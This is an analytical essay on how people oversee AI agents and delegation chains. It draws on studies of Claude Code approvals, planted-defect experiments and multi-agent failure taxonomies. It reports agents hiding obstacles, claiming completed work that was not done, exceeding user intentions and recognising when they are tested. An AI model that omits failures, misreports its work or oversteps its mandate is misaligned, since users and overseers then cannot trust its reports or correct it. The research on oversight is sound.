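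Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, offer some evidence for checking early. They planted 346 false figures in the first step of a four-agent chain that wrote financial reports, then had a program compare the figures with reference values at each hand-off. The check after the first step caught 75.4% of the false figures, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. With all three checks, 16.2% of the false figures survived into the final reports, compared with 58.4% with a single check at the end and 60.7% with no check.

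The comparison understates the value of late checks. The end check could detect errors but not correct them, whereas a user who finds an error in a final report can still refuse to act on it. The third check also had less to find, because the earlier ones had removed many of the false figures. In another of Singh and Pawar's experiments, a program with access to the reference values detected 67.1% of the false figures in the final output, compared with 91.9% after the first step. Late checks are therefore less effective than early ones, but still useful to someone who has the sources. *Sherlock* (2025) proposes a way to place automated checks under a budget. It starts with the final steps because they determine the result, then adds the first steps, whose faults spread widely, and then the intermediate steps with the most inputs.

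The other good place to check is just before an action that nobody can undo. Tomašev and colleagues argue that tasks such as making a financial trade, deleting a database or sending an email outside the organisation need stricter safeguards than drafting an email does. A check can avoid the most loss just before the action, and far less after it. Before the purchasing manager places her order, the euro error takes her a minute to sort out on C's website, but once the order is binding, it costs her the $6,500 by which C's real price exceeds B's.

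Agreement among agents is a poor guide to which answers need checking. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models agents that vote on an answer and a checker that can overrule them. In one of its settings, nine agents are each wrong 20% of the time, but in one case out of ten a shared failure raises that to 90%. In that setting, a unanimous vote is wrong about 24% of the time and a five-to-four vote about 21%, so unanimous answers deserve at least as much suspicion. But checking them helps only if the checker doesn't share the failure. If it always does, letting it overrule unanimous votes does slightly more harm than good.

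### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares checking with not checking, but users can also decline to use the output. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns agents acting on stored information, proves that a check has no value if its result could not change the decision. The agent should act whatever the check finds when little is at stake, and hold back even after a clean result when a great deal is at stake and the check is imperfect. In the ten-step example, a reviewed run costs about $76 on average, with $30 for the review and $46 in losses from errors it misses. Someone who could do the whole job correctly by hand for $60 should do that instead of using the run, reviewed or not. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, concludes that a tool pays for itself when checking costs much less than producing the output, but not when it costs nearly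 as much as making the decision.

The rule also assumes that its inputs are known and constant. Papadakis, who tested Deming's criterion on manufacturing cases, notes that it assumes continuous monitoring of the process and excludes batches made while the process was out of control. These conditions are not guaranteed in a delegation chain, where each request may be new and a developer may replace the model behind a subagent overnight. The quality of the check can also change. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models checks whose reliability is hidden and varies over time, but tests the idea only on synthetic data.

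The rule doesn't account for one reason to check, which is that users who don't know the fault rate can learn about it by checking. If reviews catch half of faulty runs, reviewing twenty runs would turn up at least one fault 85% of the time at a true fault rate of 18.3%, but only 18% of the time at a rate of 2%. A user who never reviews anything can go on believing indefinitely that the rate is 2%. This is also the best argument for occasional spot checks, which the rule otherwise gives little reason to do because it recommends checking either every run of a given kind or none.

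Finally, the person who decides whether to check may not be the one who bears the loss. If the manager would feel only $100 of a $500 loss, a review is worth about $9 to her and she will reasonably skip it, although her company would gain from it. Huang and colleagues show that giving workers AI can leave an institution worse off in this way even when every worker acts rationally. Jovchevski and colleagues judge such cases by duty rather than by cost. They consider it plausibly negligent to ignore readily available evidence when the stakes are high, but they don't count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias.

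## How closely do users check the work of AI agents?

Most evidence on how people supervise AI agents comes from programming, where agents first gained a large group of users. Much of it comes from one company, Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for permission before each of these actions. Anthropic can therefore count how often users agreed, how often they turned off the permission requests and how often they interrupted the agent while it was working. These counts come from real work rather than a simulation, but they don't show whether users missed errors.

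### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, which means the agent never had to ask for approval. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

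The rise in auto-approval looks like the complacency that Parasuraman and Manzey described, in which users become less vigilant as prompt after prompt proves harmless. Anthropic prefers a different reading, in which experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. On this reading, users who approve each action rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse a bad one at the prompt, while users who let the agent run have to stop a bad action as it happens.

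The interruptions are the main evidence for Anthropic's interpretation, but many of them have little to do with errors. Anthropic had its model Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14% the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step alone. If the same split holds for experienced users, they correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, even these users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so users may wait and inspect the result afterwards, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether they do.

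Experience may not be the cause of the change either. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings encourage beginners to approve each action. The comparison also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the following February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than others from the start to let the agent run.

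Better agents would also explain part of the change. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Stepping in less often may therefore have been sensible rather than careless.

One of Anthropic's results does not fit well with selective supervision, since users with limited attention would presumably want to focus on complex work. Among agents that customers had built on its models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that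 complex tasks may come from experienced users. The first explanation is plausible, but it means that people supervise complex tasks less because supervising them is harder, even though these tasks may need just as much supervision.

Users may also expect the agent to tell them when it needs help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Someone who has answered many sensible questions from an agent could easily conclude that it will always ask when it is unsure. That would be a form of assumed alignment, since the user would be trusting the agent to report its own uncertainty. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

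Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. Their accounts suggest that people skip checks both deliberately and without noticing. Some chose not to check work that mattered little and looked harder when the stakes were high. One called his lapses a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Another admitted that when she was really busy, she might not notice that she had stopped thinking about the output. Several recognised a lapse only after something had visibly gone wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist.

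### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported a 93% approval rate for prompts and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

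A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because an attentive user would approve every harmless command, and Anthropic grants that most prompts are probably routine. Users' permission settings are better evidence of how closely they check. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. 62% of users had either switched to a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that users still saw, so it understates how much the agent did without review.

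These shortcuts should also remove many harmless prompts and leave a larger share of doubtful ones. Yet the rejection rate fell from 7% in March to 3% in August, when one would expect it to rise if users had cleared away the harmless prompts to concentrate on the doubtful ones. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the models improved and the users changed between March and August.

Users reject 39% of plans, so they must be reading at least some of them and are probably not inattentive in general. They see a plan before most of the work has started, when they still have the request in mind. Permission prompts are more frequent, and developers must answer dozens or hundreds a day, often in the middle of other work. However, users may reject a plan only because they want a different approach, so the rejection rate does not measure how many errors they find in plans.

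Other research describes a similar division of labour. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions. *Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) examines how developers oversee software agents and the rules of thumb they apply. Dissanayake and colleagues count it among studies in which agents take over much of the execution while people remain responsible for reviewing, steering and accepting the result.

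Checking the plan in a delegation chain is useful, but it does little to protect users from errors made during execution. The purchasing manager could read the orchestrator's plan closely, correct it twice and still order from supplier C, because the first subagent misread the euro price after she had approved the plan.

### One dangerous command

To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment made for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

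Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command, with a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The drop fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure, because testers already approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, before they had much time to tire. Rarity does not fully explain the failure either, since people in Wolfe's search experiment still found most of the rare targets. However, those people were looking for targets, whereas the testers were trying to finish a coding task and the prompt interrupted them. Some testers may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their own work, and others may not have understood the command.

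Or the testers may not have cared, since they lost nothing by approving a destructive command in a throwaway environment, and reading the prompt was hardly worth the effort. Developers would probably look harder if their own database were at risk. On the other hand, people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, which should have raised the refusal rate. The experiment can't show which effect was larger.

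The decline over a session also calls for some caution. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic does not say what determined when the command appeared. If testers who got through more than 50 prompts were quicker and less careful to begin with, the drop overstates the effect of fatigue.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment when announcing that automated review would replace permission prompts as the default for most plans, a decision that is easier to justify if people do badly with prompts. The announcement omits useful details, such as how often testers refused harmless commands and which dangerous ones they recognised. An independent study might well find a higher refusal rate for dangerous commands. But even if the true rate were three times as high, people would still approve most of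 them.

There is also some evidence from real work. Anthropic reviewed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. Of the sessions that used manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a live database. This rate can't be generalized to ordinary sessions, because the sample included only flagged ones. A model also did the grading, and an old allow-rule may have let some of the actions through without a new approval. Still, the permission system didn't stop these actions, even though the users' own work was at stake.

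### Checks that miss the fault

Judging a finished piece of work takes longer than refusing a command with one click, and it can fail in more ways. In their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent about it. The code was correct on two tasks. On two others, it failed the automatic checks that came with the task, and a comment pointed out the problem. On the last two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

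Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a recorded outcome (39%). The other 43 attempts failed at different points:

| Where the attempt failed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the compulsory automatic checks | 6 |
| Further checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| A check addressed a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
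| A check exposed the defect, but the participant didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than they had to. Most of the failures came from checks that could not have found the defect. For example, one agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero. When participants produced evidence of this kind, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases, but they had much more trouble working out what to test.

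Several participants left some of the checking to the agent. One copied the instructions back to it and asked it to handle unusual cases, and another asked it to write tests and then ran them. Asking the agent to look again does not verify its work. Running tests the agent wrote provides some independent evidence, but the tests may omit a requirement that the agent misunderstood.

Participants rarely suspected that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect. They were somewhat better at judging how thorough they had been. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, also out of 5, on the task where they succeeded. But finding a defect probably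 makes people feel more thorough, so participants may not have been able to use their sense of thoroughness as a warning at the time.

Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with resolving more defects. If long use of agents gives people a better sense of when to step in, as Anthropic suggests, frequent users should have done better. However, with only 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

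Keystroke and mouse logs show that when participants resolved a silent defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. They were presumably reading and thinking. They also spent longer on the defects they resolved (10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8), though some of that time must have gone into repairs. The Claude Code counts of approvals and interruptions leave out time spent quietly reading code, so they may miss some of the most careful supervision. They may also overstate how carefully users check the work when those users click and type a great deal without testing anything that matters.

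The experiment was artificial in some respects. At least two-thirds of what the agent produced was wrong, far more than most people would tolerate in a tool they use every day, and this should have kept participants suspicious. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and so did not deserve much effort. Success rates for finding defects ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

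### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Parasuraman and Manzey argue that people monitor better for a while after they notice a failure. Dissanayake and colleagues could test this because their participants encountered both visible failures and silent defects. Overall, they found no such effect. Participants resolved about 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one.

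The researchers found a difference only when they divided up the later cases. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This could mean a single success is enough to put people at ease again.

Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that the finding is fragile. Only six people were in the group with a correct task in between, and the tasks differed widely in difficulty. The difference remained statistically significant after an adjustment for difficulty, but if those six people had resolved one more defect, a simple comparison of the two counts would no longer have been significant. The finding also fits poorly with Yang and colleagues' results on trust, which suggest that one correct task shouldn't undo the effect of a failure. Perhaps alertness fades faster than distrust, so a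 person can remember that the agent was wrong and still not check its next piece of work more closely.

Learning which defects they had missed may have had a larger effect on participants. After three tasks, they saw their results, including any silent defects they had overlooked. They resolved 51% of silent defects in the second half of the experiment, up from 28% in the first. They made extra checks about as often as before, and their average confidence hardly changed, but they recognised defects far more often. Practice could explain some of the improvement. One participant also said that the results had made him suspect a trap in the questions, which people seldom do in everyday work.

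Outside the laboratory, people rarely get such a list of what they missed.

### Intermediate outputs late in a session

All these programmers dealt with a single agent and its finished code. A study by He and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on whether people look at intermediate outputs in a multi-agent system. Its 13 participants used AMBIPOM, a prototype in which a planner assigns subtasks to four agents that specialise in code, mathematics, web search and common sense. Each participant worked on eight questions, such as how far apart two basketball players were born, and used a simpler version of the prototype for four of them. Participants had to correct any errors in the starting plans and get the right answers. The researchers designed the prototype to expose every step, so it showed each subtask as a card with its output and a log of the agent's work.

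Ten of the 13 participants reviewed the plan card by card before running anything. The other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to correct. At first, participants often recalculated figures by hand or opened individual agents' outputs and logs to find where a problem had started. In the second half of a session, they checked less as they hurried to finish, and accepted outputs that looked plausible without reviewing the steps behind them.

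The participants knew that the plans might be wrong, understood the limits of language models and could open any intermediate output with a click. If their checking declined, users who are less suspicious and see less would probably not check more closely. But the evidence consists of the researchers' observations, with no count of how many outputs participants opened early and late. The study took each person between 70 and 171 minutes, so tiredness is a likely cause. Practice is another possible cause, because the second set of questions followed the same four patterns as the first and participants may have learned which steps needed attention. Errors remained, as final answers were right on only 71% of tasks with the simpler version and 64% with the full one. Without a comparison of early and late answers, it is impossible to tell how much the lighter checking affected their accuracy.

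He and colleagues describe a "trust-fatigue paradox", in which trust rose while checking declined. The decline in checking is reasonably well supported, but the rise in trust is not. Before the tasks, participants rated their trust in the accuracy of information from language models at 3.62 out of 7 on average. Afterwards, they gave an average rating of 5.54 for their trust in two features of the prototype, which merge or split steps in a plan, to make appropriate changes. Because the ratings concern different things, a person could give a higher second rating without having come to trust either one more. Neither rating covered trust in the agents' intermediate outputs, which participants had stopped checking.

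Tiredness could explain the decline without any change in trust. *When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with verification load and fatigue among people who use AI coding assistants, and Dissanayake and colleagues cite it to support the claim that repeated verification can strain people's attention and tire them. If so, each check takes time and also makes the next check a little worse. A developer who has read 50 harmless prompts may have less attention left for the 51st than one who skipped the first 50. The simple rule for when to check leaves out this effect because it treats each decision separately.

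### Choices that no check can settle

All these studies involved an error or a harmful action that a careful person might have caught. Agents also make choices that have no single right answer, such as which measure to use or how to treat ambiguous data. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make these choices themselves.

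In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 professional analysts who regularly estimate cause and effect from data. The analysts worked with Claude Code for about an hour (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026). They estimated how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and recommended whether to expand or end the programme. They faced four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it.

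The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips on the four decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

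Both options were reasonable and the agent's arguments were honest, so following the agent was not a mistake. An analyst with no strong preference loses little by accepting a good argument, and a persuasive colleague might have had a similar effect. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on that. The finding is more about assumed alignment than carelessness, because an analyst could have checked every number and found nothing wrong without learning that the agent had been assigned a preference.

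These analysts at least saw the options and an argument for one of them. In a delegation chain, the orchestrator may make such a choice without mentioning it. For example, it might rank suppliers by unit price when the purchasing manager would have put delivery time first.

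## What can go wrong inside a chain without the user seeing it?

The purchasing manager's table has two hidden faults, a price in the wrong currency and a missing supplier. Other hidden faults can arise in a chain when the orchestrator interprets the request or writes instructions for the subagents, when one agent builds on another's work, and when agents return their results as summaries.

### The first catalogue of failures

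*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to sort such faults. It draws on traces, the step-by-step records that multi-agent systems leave behind. The first version covered 150 tasks in five open-source frameworks, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that an analysis of 150 traces, guided by human experts, identified 14 types of failure. The experts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The types fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and failures to check the result. The later dataset holds 1,642 traces, most of them labelled by a language model, from seven frameworks.

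*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists how common each type of failure was. It presents the figures as rates in its own runs, but they appear to come from Cemri and colleagues and so to describe the systems of 2025. Breakdowns between agents made up 32.3% of the failures. Because the figures are shares of failures rather than of runs, they don't show how often a chain fails. They also combine silent defects with failures that anyone would notice, such as a chain repeating one step until somebody stops it.

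*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, gives more direct evidence of silent failures. In its tests, runs that went wrong often finished without any hard error signal, which made it difficult to work out what had happened. Three additional language models then judged the failures. Each was given the system's final response and the correct answer, which the manager doesn't have, but they could still disagree about what kind of failure had occurred.

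Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough to remove these failures. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, they compare a chain to an organisation, which can fail badly if it is poorly structured, even when its members are sophisticated. They had also tried clearer role definitions and different orchestration, and found that these alone weren't enough either. Their argument about models seems partly right. A subagent can't use a fact that nobody gave it, however capable it is. But the orchestrator is also a model, and a better one should leave out fewer facts.

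### A guess where a question was needed

The manager asked for a comparison of cost, which could mean the price of the parts alone or the price plus freight and import duty. Suppose A charges $104,000 with free delivery, while B charges $98,000 plus $7,000 for freight, a total of $105,000. If the orchestrator takes "cost" to mean price alone, its table will contain only correct figures but rank B as cheaper, which is wrong for her purposes.

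Asking her would have settled the matter. Failure to ask for clarification accounted for 6.8% of the failures in the 2025 figures. In a chain, a subagent that finds its instruction unclear can usually ask only the orchestrator, not the user, and the orchestrator may answer with a guess. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents may tend not to challenge requests, because of sycophancy (a tendency to go along with whoever is asking) and a bias towards following instructions. They want developers to make agents stop when a request is harmless but too ambiguous to act on.

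Current agents do stop to ask the user before some actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model family released in July, says the largest model scored 0.98 out of 1 on a test of user confirmations for financial transactions and 0.99 for high-stakes communications. An agent would probably ask before ordering the parts, but probably not before choosing a meaning for "cost", since nothing irreversible happens at that moment. The same report found that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions the user hadn't asked for, though it did so rarely.

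### A constraint lost at a hand-off

The request also specified 10,000 units, but the instruction imagined earlier for the second subagent, "Get current unit prices for D and E from their websites", leaves that out. Suppose D charges $11 for a single part but $9.40 each on orders above 5,000. The second subagent returns $11, the third multiplies it by 10,000, and the table shows $110,000 for D, which would charge $94,000 and is the cheapest of the four suppliers. Both subagents would pass a test against their own instructions, because D's page does list $11 and the multiplication is right.

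Tomašev and colleagues offer the authority gradient, a concept from aviation and medicine, as an explanation. When one person has far more experience or authority than another, the senior may assume the junior knows more than he does and so give an incomplete request. The junior may then keep quiet about his doubts. A similar gap exists between an orchestrator, which has the whole request, and a subagent, which has only the orchestrator's instruction, even when both are copies of the same model.

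It is hard to say how often constraints disappear in this way, because the taxonomy has no separate type for a constraint that the orchestrator failed to pass on. Disobeying the task specification made up 11.8% of the 2025 failures, and withholding information from another agent made up 0.8%. Someone labelling the D example could reasonably choose either type, or neither.

Safety engineers know well that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on why autonomous systems still need human judgement, cites research on such accidents, which arise from interactions among controllers, and concludes that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that interaction can make an agent's existing failures more common and introduce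 failures that no single agent would show.

### An error that later agents build on

The first subagent's input included the euro sign. The third received "$9.50" and returned $95,000, and the orchestrator received a total with no obvious sign of an error. Each step made the error harder to trace back to the page that would expose it, and made it look more like a finding.

Singh and Pawar's planted figures, described earlier, are the best measurement of how often errors survive a chain. About four in ten dropped out before the final report even when nothing checked for them, and the rest got through. But these were false numbers in financial reports, where numbers are central, so a wrong assumption that never appears as a figure might survive more or less often.

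Later agents in a chain can also overlook missing evidence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a case study in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found anything substantial, and committed to a confident probability anyway. In the supplier comparison, the orchestrator would make the same mistake if it received nothing about E and wrote that C offers the best price of the five.

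### A summary that drops the doubts

Suppose the first subagent had been more careful and returned "C: 9.50, possibly in euros". The orchestrator is building a table with only supplier and cost columns, so it drops the remark about the currency and lists the cost as $9.50. No agent has stated anything false up to this point, except that the table shows a cost in dollars that may be in euros.

Doubts can also disappear when agents discuss a question among themselves. In another case study in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, agents criticised each other's answers and abandoned a correct minority view under pressure to agree. In a third, the agents anchored on a midpoint although they apparently interpreted the question differently. A user who read only the conclusion would have seen agreement in both cases. Because these are single cases, they show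 that summaries can lose a correct objection, but not how many do.

This kind of loss makes it harder to rely on agents' expressions of uncertainty. Even if every subagent fully stated its uncertainty, the manager would see it only if the orchestrator passed it on.

### A report of success for work not done

In the original example, the second subagent doesn't mention E. Writing "Prices collected for all assigned suppliers" would have been worse, because the orchestrator might then have had no reason to look for a gap. In the 2025 figures, 6.2% of failures involved an agent that stopped before the task was complete, and 9.1% involved a check that passed a faulty result. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* also found that failed verification strongly predicted failure of the whole task.

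Newer models still draw such complaints. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models said the models sometimes finished tasks prematurely. OpenAI replied that some testers had missed late improvements. Testers' impressions are weak evidence either way, and an agent that stops early may still report honestly that it did.

Agents' statements about themselves may also have little to do with how they behave. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired 800 agents in a game where richer spots carried a higher risk of attack by a predator. Each agent chose a spot, the pair went to the midpoint, and afterwards each agent divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner. Among 764 people who had played the same game, those who gave more weight to their partner's outcome also tended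 to be less self-serving when assigning responsibility. This link was weaker among the agents, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled for the distance between the partners' choices. The researchers caution against relying on agents' self-reports for oversight.

The experiment is limited evidence for that conclusion. The link was modest even in people, with a correlation of −0.25, and all the agents ran on one older model, Llama-3.3-70B, with personalities written into their instructions. Dividing blame also takes judgement, so an agent that does it unreliably might still be quite dependable in reporting a fact, such as whether E's page loaded.

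### Do current agents report truthfully?

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that the two new models scored about the same as September's GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The second subagent makes the same kind of omission when E's page won't load.

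Press coverage made the change sound more precise than it was. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a headline from The New Stack that Astra is "twice as likely to hide coding failures", and notes that the headline doesn't give the comparison. A rise from 1% to 2% would matter much less to users than one from 30% to 60%. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", which suggests intent, but the manager is equally misled if the agent omits the obstacle only because it wasn't instructed to report it.

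A test of whether an agent reports obstacles has to include one, but ordinary tasks often have none. The omission rate in a test will therefore usually exceed the share of everyday reports that mislead. If, for illustration, 5% of tasks met an obstacle and the agent failed to mention a fifth of those, 1% of all tasks would end with a hidden gap. That low share is not very reassuring, because users most need the report when something blocks the work, and in those cases they would have a one in five chance of not hearing about it.

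OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. So the same model may report obstacles well in one product and poorly in another. A company building a supplier-comparison tool on GPT-6.2 Astra would have to write similar instructions itself, for the orchestrator and for each subagent.

GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched its predecessor on most alignment tests but was worse at mentioning obstacles. Both can be true because a user can have better reason to trust a model's goal than its reports. For example, an agent may work honestly on the task, fail to open a page, and then leave that page out of its report.

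The agents in a chain may also run on different models. A user may know which model the orchestrator runs on, but the developer could have put the subagents on another one, perhaps to save money. In July, OpenAI tested how well the GPT-5.6 models avoid overwriting a user's changes and data. The largest model scored 0.83, and the fastest and most cost-efficient one scored 0.73. That test concerns care rather than honesty, but it suggests that good experience with an orchestrator may not carry over to subagents on a cheaper model.

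Good test results also call for some caution, because models can often tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which independently evaluated GPT-6 Astra, said the model showed so much awareness of evaluation that its low rates of misbehaviour gave no substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, Transformer reported. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than its predecessor. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) treats even unchanged scores as a decline, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. Apollo was describing its own tests of the earlier model, so it is uncertain how far its conclusion applies to OpenAI's tests of the newer one.

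OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's internal Codex tasks. In it, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the largest GPT-5.6 model. These tasks are closer to real work than designed scenarios are, but they cover only one company's coding, and the overview gives only the ratio of flags.

In little more than four months, OpenAI's models first went beyond users' intentions more often than before, then received half as many serious flags, and then became more likely to leave obstacles out of their reports. A user's experience of one version is therefore a weak basis for trusting the next. Users who assume alignment are trusting particular models in a particular product, and those who see only the orchestrator may not know which models those are.

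### Assurance at second hand

Tomašev and colleagues give several reasons why the first person in a delegation chain often can't watch the subagents directly and has to depend on reports. Delegation can be recursive, meaning that a subagent may have the authority to divide its own task and pass parts to agents the user has never heard of. Records of the work may contain private or proprietary data, so the delegator gets attestations (statements that the work is progressing as agreed) from a trusted service instead of the raw logs. Even when the logs are open, reading long reasoning traces and switching between tasks is demanding enough to make people miss errors.

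They conclude that agents' work on subtasks is currently too opaque for robust oversight, and that this opacity makes it hard to tell incompetence from malice. The manager therefore has only second-hand assurance that a price is right, because the orchestrator is repeating what a subagent reported.

Often this assurance consists only of silence, as when a table arrives without warnings. How much silence is worth depends on whether an agent would notice a fault and whether the warning would reach her. Let *p* be the chance that a run contains a fault, *d* the chance that some agent notices it, *r* the chance that each agent in line passes the warning on, and *n* the number of agents it must get through. Without false alarms, the chance of a fault after no warning arrives is

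*p* × (1 − *d* × *rⁿ*) / (1 − *p* × *d* × *rⁿ*).

Suppose 10% of runs are faulty and an agent notices 90% of the faults. The user learns about the missing supplier only if two agents report it, the second subagent and the orchestrator. In a longer chain, four agents might have to report a fault before the user learns of it.

| Chance that each agent passes a warning on | Chance of a fault after silence, two agents | Chance of a fault after silence, four agents |
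|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.9% | 4.4% |
| 70% | 5.8% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 7.9% | 9.5% |

In the bottom right corner, hearing of no fault lowers the user's estimate of the chance of one from 10% to only 9.5%, even though an agent noticed nine faults out of ten. A tendency to leave things out of reports would be a nuisance in a single assistant, but in a longer chain it can make silence almost worthless as evidence that nothing went wrong.

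The calculation treats the agents as independent. If they all run on one model and tend to leave out the same things, the later agents will probably keep a warning that the first one passes on, and a long chain may be little worse than a short one. But similar agents are also less likely to catch what another missed. Tomašev and colleagues warn that delegating to agents that are too similar makes their failures coincide.

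Passing warnings on helps only if some agent can notice the fault. The second subagent can see that E's page failed, so the manager could reasonably expect to hear of it. But no agent can know that by "cost" she meant the delivered price. At most, an agent could notice that the word is ambiguous. A report that every step succeeded gives her almost no evidence about whether they were the right steps.

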